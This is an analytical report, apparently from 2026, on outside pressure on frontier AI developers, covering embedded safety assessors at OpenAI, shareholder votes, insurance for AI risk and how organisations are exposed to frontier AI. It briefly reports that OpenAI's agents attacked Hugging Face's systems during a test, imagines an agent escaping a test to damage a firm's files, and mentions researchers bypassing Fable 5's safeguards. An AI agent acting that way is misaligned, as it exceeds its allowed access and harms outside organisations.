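Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce staff would start in early December, unpaid. OpenAI would approve the team, decide on requests for more access and ask for redactions, but Transluce would report which of those access requests OpenAI had refused. It would also give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access, the phrase Altman had used in September.

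Other researchers were more critical. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards existed for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Transluce's account of its terms supports much of the criticism.

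The difference in access matters because outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked that company's systems in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the argument, but it is right about the timing. The new pilots are an improvement because they include access during training, although evaluators still can't look around as freely as employees can.

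Better access does not guarantee that the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This may well be a good reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered. But readers have to trust METR's judgement where they can't see the evidence.

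### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang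 said the dismissals were a warning to remaining staff not to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

OpenAI's account is quite different. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had discussed in their public letter, and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They also said OpenAI was still committed to embedded assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

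OpenAI chose not to discuss the details publicly, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage contact with evaluators, because employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to say nothing. Balesni said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak, though he is not a neutral witness.

Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut ties with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors in November. Korbak still thought that OpenAI was backing away from the September promise, and the terms partly support his view. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the team can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally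 confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

### Employees, rankings and consumers

Employees have more influence over norms than most outsiders because they know what their company does and are hard to replace. "Pacing the Frontier", an employee letter about the speed of development, had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch, enough to show colleagues that they are not alone. But signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so an employer cannot tell from the total how many people it would lose by ignoring them.

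Resignations are a clearer signal. Coxon left Anthropic a few days before Amodei's September essay and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". CNBC connects the essay to departures like his, but Amodei gave other reasons for writing it, including the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ reports that the attack also contributed to Coxon's resignation, so the same event may have prompted both men to speak. Someone who resigns also gives up any say in the company's next decision. Anthropic still has to work with critics who stay, such as Evan Hubinger. He leads its stress-testing of whether its models do what they should, and he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

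Published rankings rely on embarrassment, because an organisation asks every developer the same questions and publishes the answers or scores, which makes a company that discloses little look worse than its rivals. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named its outside testers, including METR and Apollo, and said that they had tested early versions of its o3 model. But Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquired its training data, because its answer listed only broad types of source, such as public web pages and material from partners. A ranking can reward a company for describing what it already does, but Stanford's evidently did not make OpenAI reveal something it preferred to keep private.

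Consumers can leave more easily than business customers whose work depends on a model. In early 2026, some ChatGPT users called for a boycott over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, and OpenAI revised the agreement soon afterwards. The revision does not show that the boycott worked, because OpenAI also faced pressure from critics, some of its own staff and the example of Anthropic's refusal. Cancelled subscriptions would be better evidence than deleted apps, since people who deleted the app may never have paid, but only if the users did not return.

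### What else could explain a change of course?

OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors had several possible causes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to sign, and notes that California sued the company in the same week over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. OpenAI wrote only that the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

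Neither California's lawsuit nor the accord can have started the plan. OpenAI was already finalising contracts on 9 October, before the lawsuit, and Altman had made his promise 17 days before the accord. Amodei made his promise on the same day as Altman, which makes imitation the most likely trigger, although both men were also reacting to the Hugging Face attack. The accord and the lawsuit may still have made it harder for OpenAI to back out.

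The practice predates the pledge. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) praised independent assessments ten months earlier. On 5 November, METR published the results of 11 weeks of work at Anthropic, so its access must have begun by 20 August, before Amodei's essay. The pledge probably widened that access and made it harder to withdraw quietly.

Public support can also come too late to have any influence. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills in September, one creating a framework for independent organisations to verify AI safety and the other creating a register of AI auditors. CNBC reports that Anthropic had supported both in August, while OpenAI formally endorsed them on the day he signed. OpenAI's endorsement may have been sincere, but it could no longer affect whether the bills passed.

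Developers also abandon norms, or parts of them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the unconditional promise to pause from its framework but kept publishing risk reports and letting METR examine them. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both developers kept their frameworks but loosened the commitments that could have made them fall behind rivals. This shows that other people's expectations were not strong enough to hold the companies to their original promises once rivals could gain from the delay. Those promises may still have been sincere, and they may have affected decisions while they lasted.

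An organisation that relies on a developer's safety framework should therefore read the current version and look for commitments that depend on what competitors do, because these are the most likely to lapse when the developer falls behind.

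## Do investors and insurers have more leverage?

A developer that can ignore a customer or a critic still has to raise money, and its business customers expect it to carry insurance. An investor who objects to a company's actions can sell the shares (economists call this "exit") or keep them and vote or negotiate ("voice"). An insurer can charge more, demand precautions or refuse cover.

### What happens when an investor sells

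Selling a share in a listed company changes who owns the share but takes no money out of the company. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), Berk and van Binsbergen consider two indirect ways the sale could still affect the company. The new owner might press the company harder to behave well, but this is unlikely because the person who sold on principle probably cared more about its behaviour than the buyer does. The sales might also lower the share price and so raise the company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors, which would make some projects no longer worth funding.

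The size of this second effect depends on how much of the market socially conscious investors hold, what fraction of companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' returns move with the rest of the market. The last factor matters because investors need little persuading to hold more of one stock and less of another if they see the two as near-equivalents. In the United States, socially conscious investors hold less than 2 percent of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies, and the returns move closely together. From these figures, Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.0044 percentage points (0.44 basis points), or $440,000 a year for a company raising $10 billion. They estimate that socially conscious investors would need to hold over 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

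They also found that joining or leaving the index that the largest social index fund tracks had little effect on a company's share price.

Other estimates are higher. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk says the predicted effect rises to 8 basis points, or $8 million a year on the same $10 billion, with a trade group's much larger count of socially conscious money. Advisor Perspectives (2022) cites a 2019 study in which companies with markedly worse environmental and social scores had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher. On $10 billion, that would be about $156 million a year, enough to affect some decisions. But investors may demand higher returns from such companies because they expect lawsuits or new taxes, so the study does not show that investors selling on principle caused the difference.

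Shares in frontier developers have fewer close substitutes than shares in most companies, so a large sale might move their price more than the model suggests. But they do not lack buyers, as Anthropic's share sale in November showed.

### The case for keeping the shares

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) makes a theoretical case for voting instead. In its model, a company can pay a cost *d* to avoid causing damage *h* to the public, so it should pay whenever *h* is greater than *d*. Shareholders vote on whether it pays, and each gives some weight to other people's welfare.

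Suppose the damage is $100 million and prevention costs $60 million. A shareholder who owns 0.001 percent of the company loses $600 if it pays for prevention, while society gains $40 million overall. Even if she values other people's welfare at a thousandth of her own, that gain is worth $40,000 to her, so she votes for prevention. If a majority of shareholders care at least this much about others, the company prevents the damage.

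If she sells instead, less scrupulous investors buy more of the shares and offset much of the effect. In the model, selling achieves the best outcome only if everybody is significantly socially responsible. But if most shareholders are purely selfish, voting achieves nothing, and selling is the better option even though its effect is weak.

The argument depends on several conditions that frontier AI does not meet. The model assumes that everybody knows how large the damage is, but shareholders disagree about whether frontier AI systems are dangerous at all. It assumes that shareholder votes are binding, whereas boards can decline most American shareholder proposals even if they pass. It also leaves out existing corporate governance rules, including those that give founders extra votes.

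### How shareholders have voted on AI

At Alphabet and Meta, founders hold special shares with ten votes each. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that this gave them 52.9 percent of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8 percent at Meta, though they own less than 20 percent of either company's economic value. Neither company publishes its voting results by type of share. The filings analysis *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and the blog post *Meta AGM Results* estimate how other shareholders voted by assuming that the holders of the special shares (at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone) voted as the board recommended.

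| 2026 proposal | Support as counted | Estimate without those votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: give the audit committee oversight of AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta: report on data used to train AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

Founder control therefore hides a good deal of dissent, but even without it, none of these proposals would have passed. Proposals to give every share one vote would have received much more support, an estimated 96 percent at Alphabet and 85 percent at Meta.

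Amazon's founder has no such block of special shares, yet the highest support for an AI proposal there was only 18.4 percent. That proposal asked how the company would meet its climate commitments given AI's demand for energy. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all told shareholders to reject it, arguing that they already published enough about climate. Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. The mix of proposals changed over those years, so the fall does not necessarily mean investors care less.

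Some shareholder proposals never reach a vote. In 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission agreed to only five of Amazon's twelve requests to leave proposals off the company's ballot. The commission stopped reviewing such requests for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon wanted to exclude that season went to a vote.

The analysis of Alphabet's meeting suggests that one proposal may have influenced the company anyway. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal about its audit committee. But shareholders usually submit proposals for a June meeting in the preceding autumn or winter, so Alphabet may have created the committee before it received the proposal. Most of the AI proposals at the meeting were requests for reports, and nobody proposed delaying or withholding a model.

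### Investors with more to offer than money

A cloud provider that both invests in a developer and supplies its computing power has much more influence than an ordinary shareholder. The developer cannot quickly replace the provider, which can negotiate over the price and timing of new capacity and over who else may sell the developer's models.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how an investor can have influence without a board seat. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing, but had no seat on the board that dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. After the dismissal, Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of them threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within days. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible, though most of the pressure came from the employees.

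Microsoft used its influence to protect the company's leadership and continuity, which is what a strategic investor usually wants. A cloud provider earns more when a developer trains larger models and serves more customers. It might insist on better security, since a breach could damage its own business, but it would lose money by insisting on a slower schedule.

Before a fund invests in a private round, it can negotiate for regular information, a seat on the board or a commitment to outside testing. But the fund is easy to replace. If it put $100 million into a round the size of Anthropic's $3.5 billion Series E, it would supply less than 3 percent of the money, and the developer could drop it if other investors were waiting.

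Berk and van Binsbergen likewise argue that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little because somebody else will fund it. They think investors have more impact when they pay for worthwhile projects that would lose money. In AI, that could mean funding independent evaluators or research that no developer has a commercial reason to do. A refusal may matter more in private markets than in public ones, however. Broccardo and colleagues cite a review which found that exit can affect valuations and the cost of capital outside listed shares. A lead investor's public withdrawal might therefore hurt a young developer with few other offers. It would hurt Anthropic much less now that the company can sell shares on the stock market.

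### How an insurer can make a company safer

Insurance can make people careless because somebody else will pay for part of the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, so he has a stake in the question, although the company did not fund the research.

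Insurers have four main ways to influence safety:

- **Pricing.** If an insurer thinks a company has a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 million loss, the expected cost is $1 million. A precaution that halves the chance saves the insurer $500,000, some of which it can pass on through a lower premium. The company then has a reason to adopt the precaution if it costs less than the discount.
- **Required precautions.** The insurer can make cover conditional on a safety practice and inspect the company to check. American Nuclear Insurers keeps nuclear engineers on its staff, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums to what the inspectors find.
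- **Refusal.** This works if customers, lenders or the law require the company to be insured. Business customers already expect AI developers to carry general liability and cyber insurance, so a developer that lost its cover could lose sales.
- **Investigation.** After a loss, the insurer finds out what went wrong and can refuse to pay if the company broke the policy's terms. It can also use what it learns to change the terms for everyone else.

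There is some evidence that insurance can reduce risk. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. Insurance also appears to have reduced severe pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks. But for frequent, minor pollution, it sometimes made companies less careful.

Insurers can also reduce what they pay out without reducing harm. Trout cites research on cyber insurance, where insurers have helped policyholders hire lawyers who hide damaging information. He therefore favours strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was not careless, and so leaves less to argue about in court.

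### Why frontier AI is hard to insure

Trout finds that insurance adds little where the market already punishes mistakes. A developer whose model keeps giving customers wrong answers will lose business, so it has a reason to fix the problem even without an insurer. Developers have less reason to prevent rare disasters that harm people who are not customers, because they are racing one another, their founders tend to be optimistic, and research on unlikely accidents rarely wins market share. An insurer that stood to lose billions of dollars would have a strong reason to pay attention to the risks developers neglect.

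But insurers do not want this business. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, so a $100 billion disaster would leave at least $80 billion uninsured. Existing policies also almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which include much of what people fear from advanced AI.

Insurers also have almost no record of past losses, and AI models change before one can build up. Insurers can manage without much data if they know what kinds of loss to expect, as they do with nuclear accidents. They did badly with terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and with business closures during the pandemic because they had not seriously considered losses of that kind.

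Limited liability weakens a developer's demand for insurance. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested, so it has little reason to insure against a claim that would bankrupt it. Trout judged in 2025 that a $20 billion claim could bankrupt many AI start-ups but not Alphabet or Microsoft. Anthropic has since raised four times that sum in a single share sale, so such a claim is now less likely to bankrupt it. Developers still have little reason to insure against a much larger disaster, and the victims would bear the losses that the company could not pay.

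Trout does not think this is the main distortion. He doubts that Altman or Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This also counts against relying on premiums alone, since a chief executive who would ignore a $20 billion reserve might also ignore the price of a policy. An insurer would also have to influence the company through inspections and policy conditions.

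Trout proposes a legal requirement for a few leading developers to buy large insurance policies that cover only catastrophes. One specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. If the law instead required thousands of businesses to insure against all sorts of AI failures, with limits of around $100 million, insurers would compete on price and learn about the risk only as claims came in. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the one firm they cover, so nobody independent would check those developers.

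Such a policy could influence decisions that no customer can. Trout expects insurers to charge more than 10 percent of the policy's limit for a risk this new, or at least $2 billion a year for $20 billion of cover. If the insurer halved the premium for a developer that waited for outside tests, the developer would save $1 billion. That is more than the $650 million in revenue it would lose by waiting, a loss that a single customer making the same request could not offset. But nobody yet has the evidence to justify a discount of that size, and a developer would be unlikely to buy the policy unless the law required it.

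### What insurers cover now

Businesses' existing insurance covers many ordinary AI failures, usually without mentioning AI. A technology company's professional liability policy might pay if an AI agent gave bad advice, and a general liability policy might pay if an AI system in a machine injured someone. According to Trout, brokers told researchers they expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far. Where the wording is unclear, courts tend to side with the policyholder.

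Insurers have started to remove this silent cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, announced new exclusions for generative AI in late 2025. Under an exclusion, policyholders bear the loss themselves, which gives them a reason to be more careful, but the insurer no longer has a reason to help them reduce the risk.

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Trout's employer insures AI agents and audits them against its own standard, AIUC-1. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) points to cyber insurance as a precedent, because cyber insurers turn away companies with poor security or charge them more.

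These policies mostly concern businesses that build or use AI products, and only indirectly concern frontier developers. The regional bank's insurer could require an employee to approve any large payment an AI agent proposes. The bank could comply without involving the developer, and the insurer could check that it had. If many insurers also asked for evidence about the underlying model, the developer would have a reason to supply it, much as software vendors supply SOC 2 reports.

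An insurer is unlikely to go to that trouble for one bank. Trout reports from conversations in the industry that policies above about $100 million receive disproportionate attention, while smaller ones get standard terms. Insurers also have good reason to limit how much AI risk they take on, because many customers could claim at once. If a thousand banks use the same model and it fails, all of them may suffer losses on the same day.

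### Can markets govern AI?

Tomei and colleagues propose using insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence together, supported by standard disclosures about AI systems. Once buyers, lenders and insurers can see the risks, they can charge risky companies more. The paper expresses the value of an AI investment as:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected profit, σ(X) measures how widely the result could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation.

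Suppose a developer expects $10 billion from releasing a model quickly, with a standard deviation (σ) of $8 billion, and $9.5 billion from releasing it more carefully, with a σ of $6 billion. If λ, the weight investors give to risk, is 0.5, they value the quick release at $6 billion and the careful one at $6.5 billion, so they prefer the careful one. If λ falls to 0.1, the values become $9.2 billion and $8.9 billion, and they prefer the quick release. Tomei and colleagues say that λ is low when investors are excited about AI, which means this form of governance is weakest during a boom.

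The formula also leaves out damage to other people unless the company has to pay for it. Suppose the quick release has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of harm to others, and the careful one has none. If the developer were liable for all of it and could pay, the expected cost would be $500 million. The quick release would then be worth $8.7 billion, less than the careful one even at the lower λ. Disclosing the risk without this liability would not change the decision in this example.

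In the paper's example of commercial property, insurers raised premiums for buildings in disaster-prone areas, and owners installed new roofs to lower their premiums. Conditions were better for a market there than in frontier AI development, because owners stood to lose their own buildings and insurers had long experience of storm damage. A business deciding whether to let an AI agent handle refunds is in a fairly similar position, since it will bear most of the cost of mistakes and can count them, but a developer deciding whether to train a more powerful model is not.

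Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect the public, and they accept that insurers need clearer law and better technical methods. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a RAND study based partly on interviews and tabletop exercises, also recommends that investors and insurers build safety criteria into their checks. This is sensible advice, but the study identifies steps these groups could take without reporting the results of taking them.

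Better disclosure would help insurers only if it let them compare developers' risks. An insurer could use California's anonymised incident reports to estimate how often serious incidents happen across the industry, but not to decide which developers should pay higher premiums.

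## How does frontier AI expose organisations that do not control it?

Organisations that have little influence over frontier AI, and can insure against only part of the risk, still need to know how it could affect them. In 2026 they were exposed in five main ways: a supplier could withdraw or change a model, a developer's own systems could harm outsiders, attackers could use AI, competition and work could change, and a government could restrict a supplier. Some of these channels can also bring benefits. For example, a company's staff can use a model to find the same security flaws that a criminal could use it to find.

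### Losing a model, or getting back a different one

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the model for all customers the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July, about 18 days after the order.

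Few customers can have suffered much, because the model had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. But a contract would not have protected anyone who did depend on the model. Even the 180-day notice period the imaginary insurer wanted would have been useless, because Anthropic had to obey the order at once. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce" between the company and the administration, so customers cannot rule out another such order.

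The restored model also behaved differently. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique behind the government's concern in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead. A business that had tested Fable 5 on its own software in June would have had to test it again in July.

OpenAI's plan to stop supplying Cursor gave customers more warning but kept them uncertain for longer. Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among several companies' models. Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it in August. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end the contract on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said Musk's companies had broken agreements before, and its contract allowed it to cancel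 after a change of ownership. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract permitted.

On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Programmers had spent 96 days not knowing whether they would lose the models, although IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) pointed out that they could have kept using some of them by connecting their own OpenAI accounts. A company that moved to another tool in October still had the expense of switching, even though the cutoff never happened.

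### Harm from a developer's own systems

During a test in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations. An agent that gets out of a test could in principle reach any organisation whose systems are connected to the internet, including those that don't work in AI.

A developer's customers may have contractual rights, such as notice, audit reports or compensation, but outsiders have none. An outsider may be able to sue, but the developer holds most of the records that would show what went wrong. California could afford to sue OpenAI over the attack, but a small company would struggle to pay for a similar case. Choosing a more careful supplier would not protect an outsider, because a developer can harm organisations that buy nothing from it.

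One prominent attack is not enough to estimate how often this will happen, but it shows that a list of an organisation's AI suppliers will leave out some of the developers that could harm it.

### Attackers with better tools

The order against Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic then ran its own tests and concluded that many weaker models could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

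Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale. If the result is right, withdrawing the newest model would not have taken this help away from criminals. A company with outdated software is also exposed to criminals using older, cheaper models.

Defenders can use the same abilities. In early July, the US cybersecurity agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws in government software, according to *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’* (Nayyar, 2026), a commentary on AI regulation. Mythos 5 is built on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic had limited it to a few trusted partners, so large organisations may get such help well before small ones. None of this evidence measures how much extra damage AI has allowed criminals to do.

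### Changes in competition and work

The share of US companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33 percent in January 2026 to 42 percent in August, compared with 22 percent of all US businesses, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). These figures don't measure whether that use is profitable.

Suppose a thirty-person accounting firm has banned AI. It charges $1,000 for a company tax return that costs $900 to prepare, for a profit of $100. If AI cuts its rivals' costs by 15 percent, they save $135 a return. If they pass half of that on to customers, the market price falls to $932.50, and the firm loses two-thirds of its profit without having made a mistake or bought any AI. But if AI turns out to be expensive and unreliable, the rivals have wasted their money and the firm gains customers.

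AI can also affect the firm by changing jobs at other organisations. If the firm runs the payroll for a call centre that replaces half its staff with AI agents, the firm loses payroll work.

A software company that resells a frontier model depends on a supplier that may also compete for its customers. IDC argues that withdrawing its models from Cursor would have strengthened OpenAI's own programming tool, Codex, and turned access to models into a competitive weapon. OpenAI gave a different reason, and its later reversal suggests that it also valued keeping Cursor's customers.

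### Government decisions about a supplier

The order against Fable 5 came ten days after the White House's order on voluntary testing, which stated that it did not create any compulsory licence. A customer who had relied on that wording would have been unprepared for the restriction. Press reports quoted by Nayyar gave several possible reasons for it, including Anthropic's decision to give access to Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company with links to China. Anthropic's other customers could not influence that decision and probably did not know about it.

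*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. When Mythos 5 first became available again in late June, only selected American organisations could use it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also affected defence contractors that had taken no part in it.

Organisations outside the United States are most exposed through this channel, but American ones are affected too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of their AI's users. An American bank with foreign employees could find that only some of its staff are allowed to use a model.

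An organisation that moves to a Chinese supplier is still exposed to a government's decisions, in this case China's. Nayyar cites reports from July that Beijing had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. An organisation can download an open model and run it on its own computers, where no government can simply switch it off. But the most attractive open models are Chinese, and Nayyar warns that they bring similar supply chain risks.

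### A company that uses no AI

The accounting firm's ban protects it from some real problems, such as an employee pasting a client's records into a chatbot. But all five channels could still affect it:

| Channel | What could happen to the firm |
|---|---|
| Supply | Its document-scanning contractor depends on a model that the developer withdraws |
| Developers' own systems | An agent gets out of a test and damages the firm's files |
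| Attackers | A criminal imitates a client's voice and asks for a tax refund to go to a new account |
| Competition and work | Rivals cut their prices, and clients cut the jobs behind the firm's payroll fees |
| Government decisions | An export order stops a foreign client's bookkeeping software, and its accounts arrive late |

Some of these losses would be small. Late accounts are a nuisance, for instance, whereas a two-thirds fall in profit could close the firm.

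### What large companies acknowledge

The study by Saeri and colleagues is the first systematic attempt to find out which AI risks large companies acknowledge in public. It worked in four steps:

1. The researchers took the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value on 15 December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.
2. They searched the companies' websites, collected every company's annual report and used AI agents to look for anything missing. After screening almost 14,000 search results, they kept 539 documents. In June 2026 they invited 178 of the companies to correct the record, and 16 responded.
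3. They searched the documents for 165 terms connected with AI, its risks and possible safeguards, and extracted 7,085 passages.
4. A language model, GPT-5.2, compared each passage with a list of 24 AI risks. Human reviewers then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk.

Any statement that recognised a risk as real or relevant counted as an acknowledgement, even if the company described no response. In a check of 500 passages, the model agreed with human coders about whether a passage mentioned any risk at least as well as the coders agreed with one another. But agreement between the coders was sometimes only moderate, so what counts as an acknowledgement is partly a matter of judgement.

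Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 percent acknowledged none, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 70 percent. For this estimate, the researchers counted each company in the random sample nine times, because those 100 companies represented the other 900.

The largest 100 companies most often acknowledged the risks of discrimination (41 percent), AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks (35 percent), fraud and scams (29 percent), loss of privacy (26 percent) and damage to the value of human creativity (25 percent). These five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements. Only 3 percent of the companies acknowledged inequality and unemployment. None acknowledged the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, or competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers or states release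 unsafe systems.

### Comparing companies with experts

To judge whether these risks mattered most, the researchers used their own survey of AI risk specialists, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In this Delphi study, experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasoning and could then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel included risk practitioners from financial services and other large companies, according to the project's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

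For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy. Here are the five risks they rated most severe, on the assumption that companies and governments added no new safeguards:

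| Risk | Experts' average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Largest 100 companies acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 0% |
| False information | 12.8% | 16% |

Companies' acknowledgement of the risks did not track how severe experts considered them. The rank correlation was −0.16 (95 percent confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28), on a scale where 1 means that companies and experts ranked the risks in the same order and −1 means opposite orders. This interval excludes a close match but is compatible with a weak positive or a moderate negative relationship.

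For each extra point that experts gave a sector on a five-point scale of vulnerability to a risk, companies in that sector were 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge the risk. But even in sectors that the experts rated extremely vulnerable, companies failed to acknowledge the risk 77 percent of the time.

### How far to trust the experts

The Delphi percentages are weak forecasts. Saeri and colleagues concede that there is no historical record from which to calculate how often dangerous capabilities or concentration of power lead to a catastrophe. Experts could partly base a figure for cybercrime on past losses, but for many other risks they had to rely on theory and analogy. They disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were.

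They may also have been more worried than other experts. Some volunteered through a public form, and each rated only the risks in their own field. In earlier research, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme events than people with proven forecasting records did. The paper reports that its estimates are broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but a factor of ten is the difference between 20 percent and 2 percent, which would matter a great deal to a company deciding how much to spend.

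The comparison with companies is more reliable than the percentages because it uses only the order of the risks, so the correlation would stay the same if the experts exaggerated every risk equally. But the order could still be wrong if they exaggerated unfamiliar risks more than familiar ones. The five most severe risks also had nearly identical scores, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. So the ratings support the claim that companies seldom mention several risks that worry specialists, but a company cannot use them to decide which of those risks should come first.

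### What silence can and cannot show

A company that does not publicly acknowledge a risk may still be managing it. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported a safeguard, while only 68 acknowledged any of the risks, so at least three reported a safeguard without acknowledging any of them. A company can also acknowledge a risk and do nothing about it.

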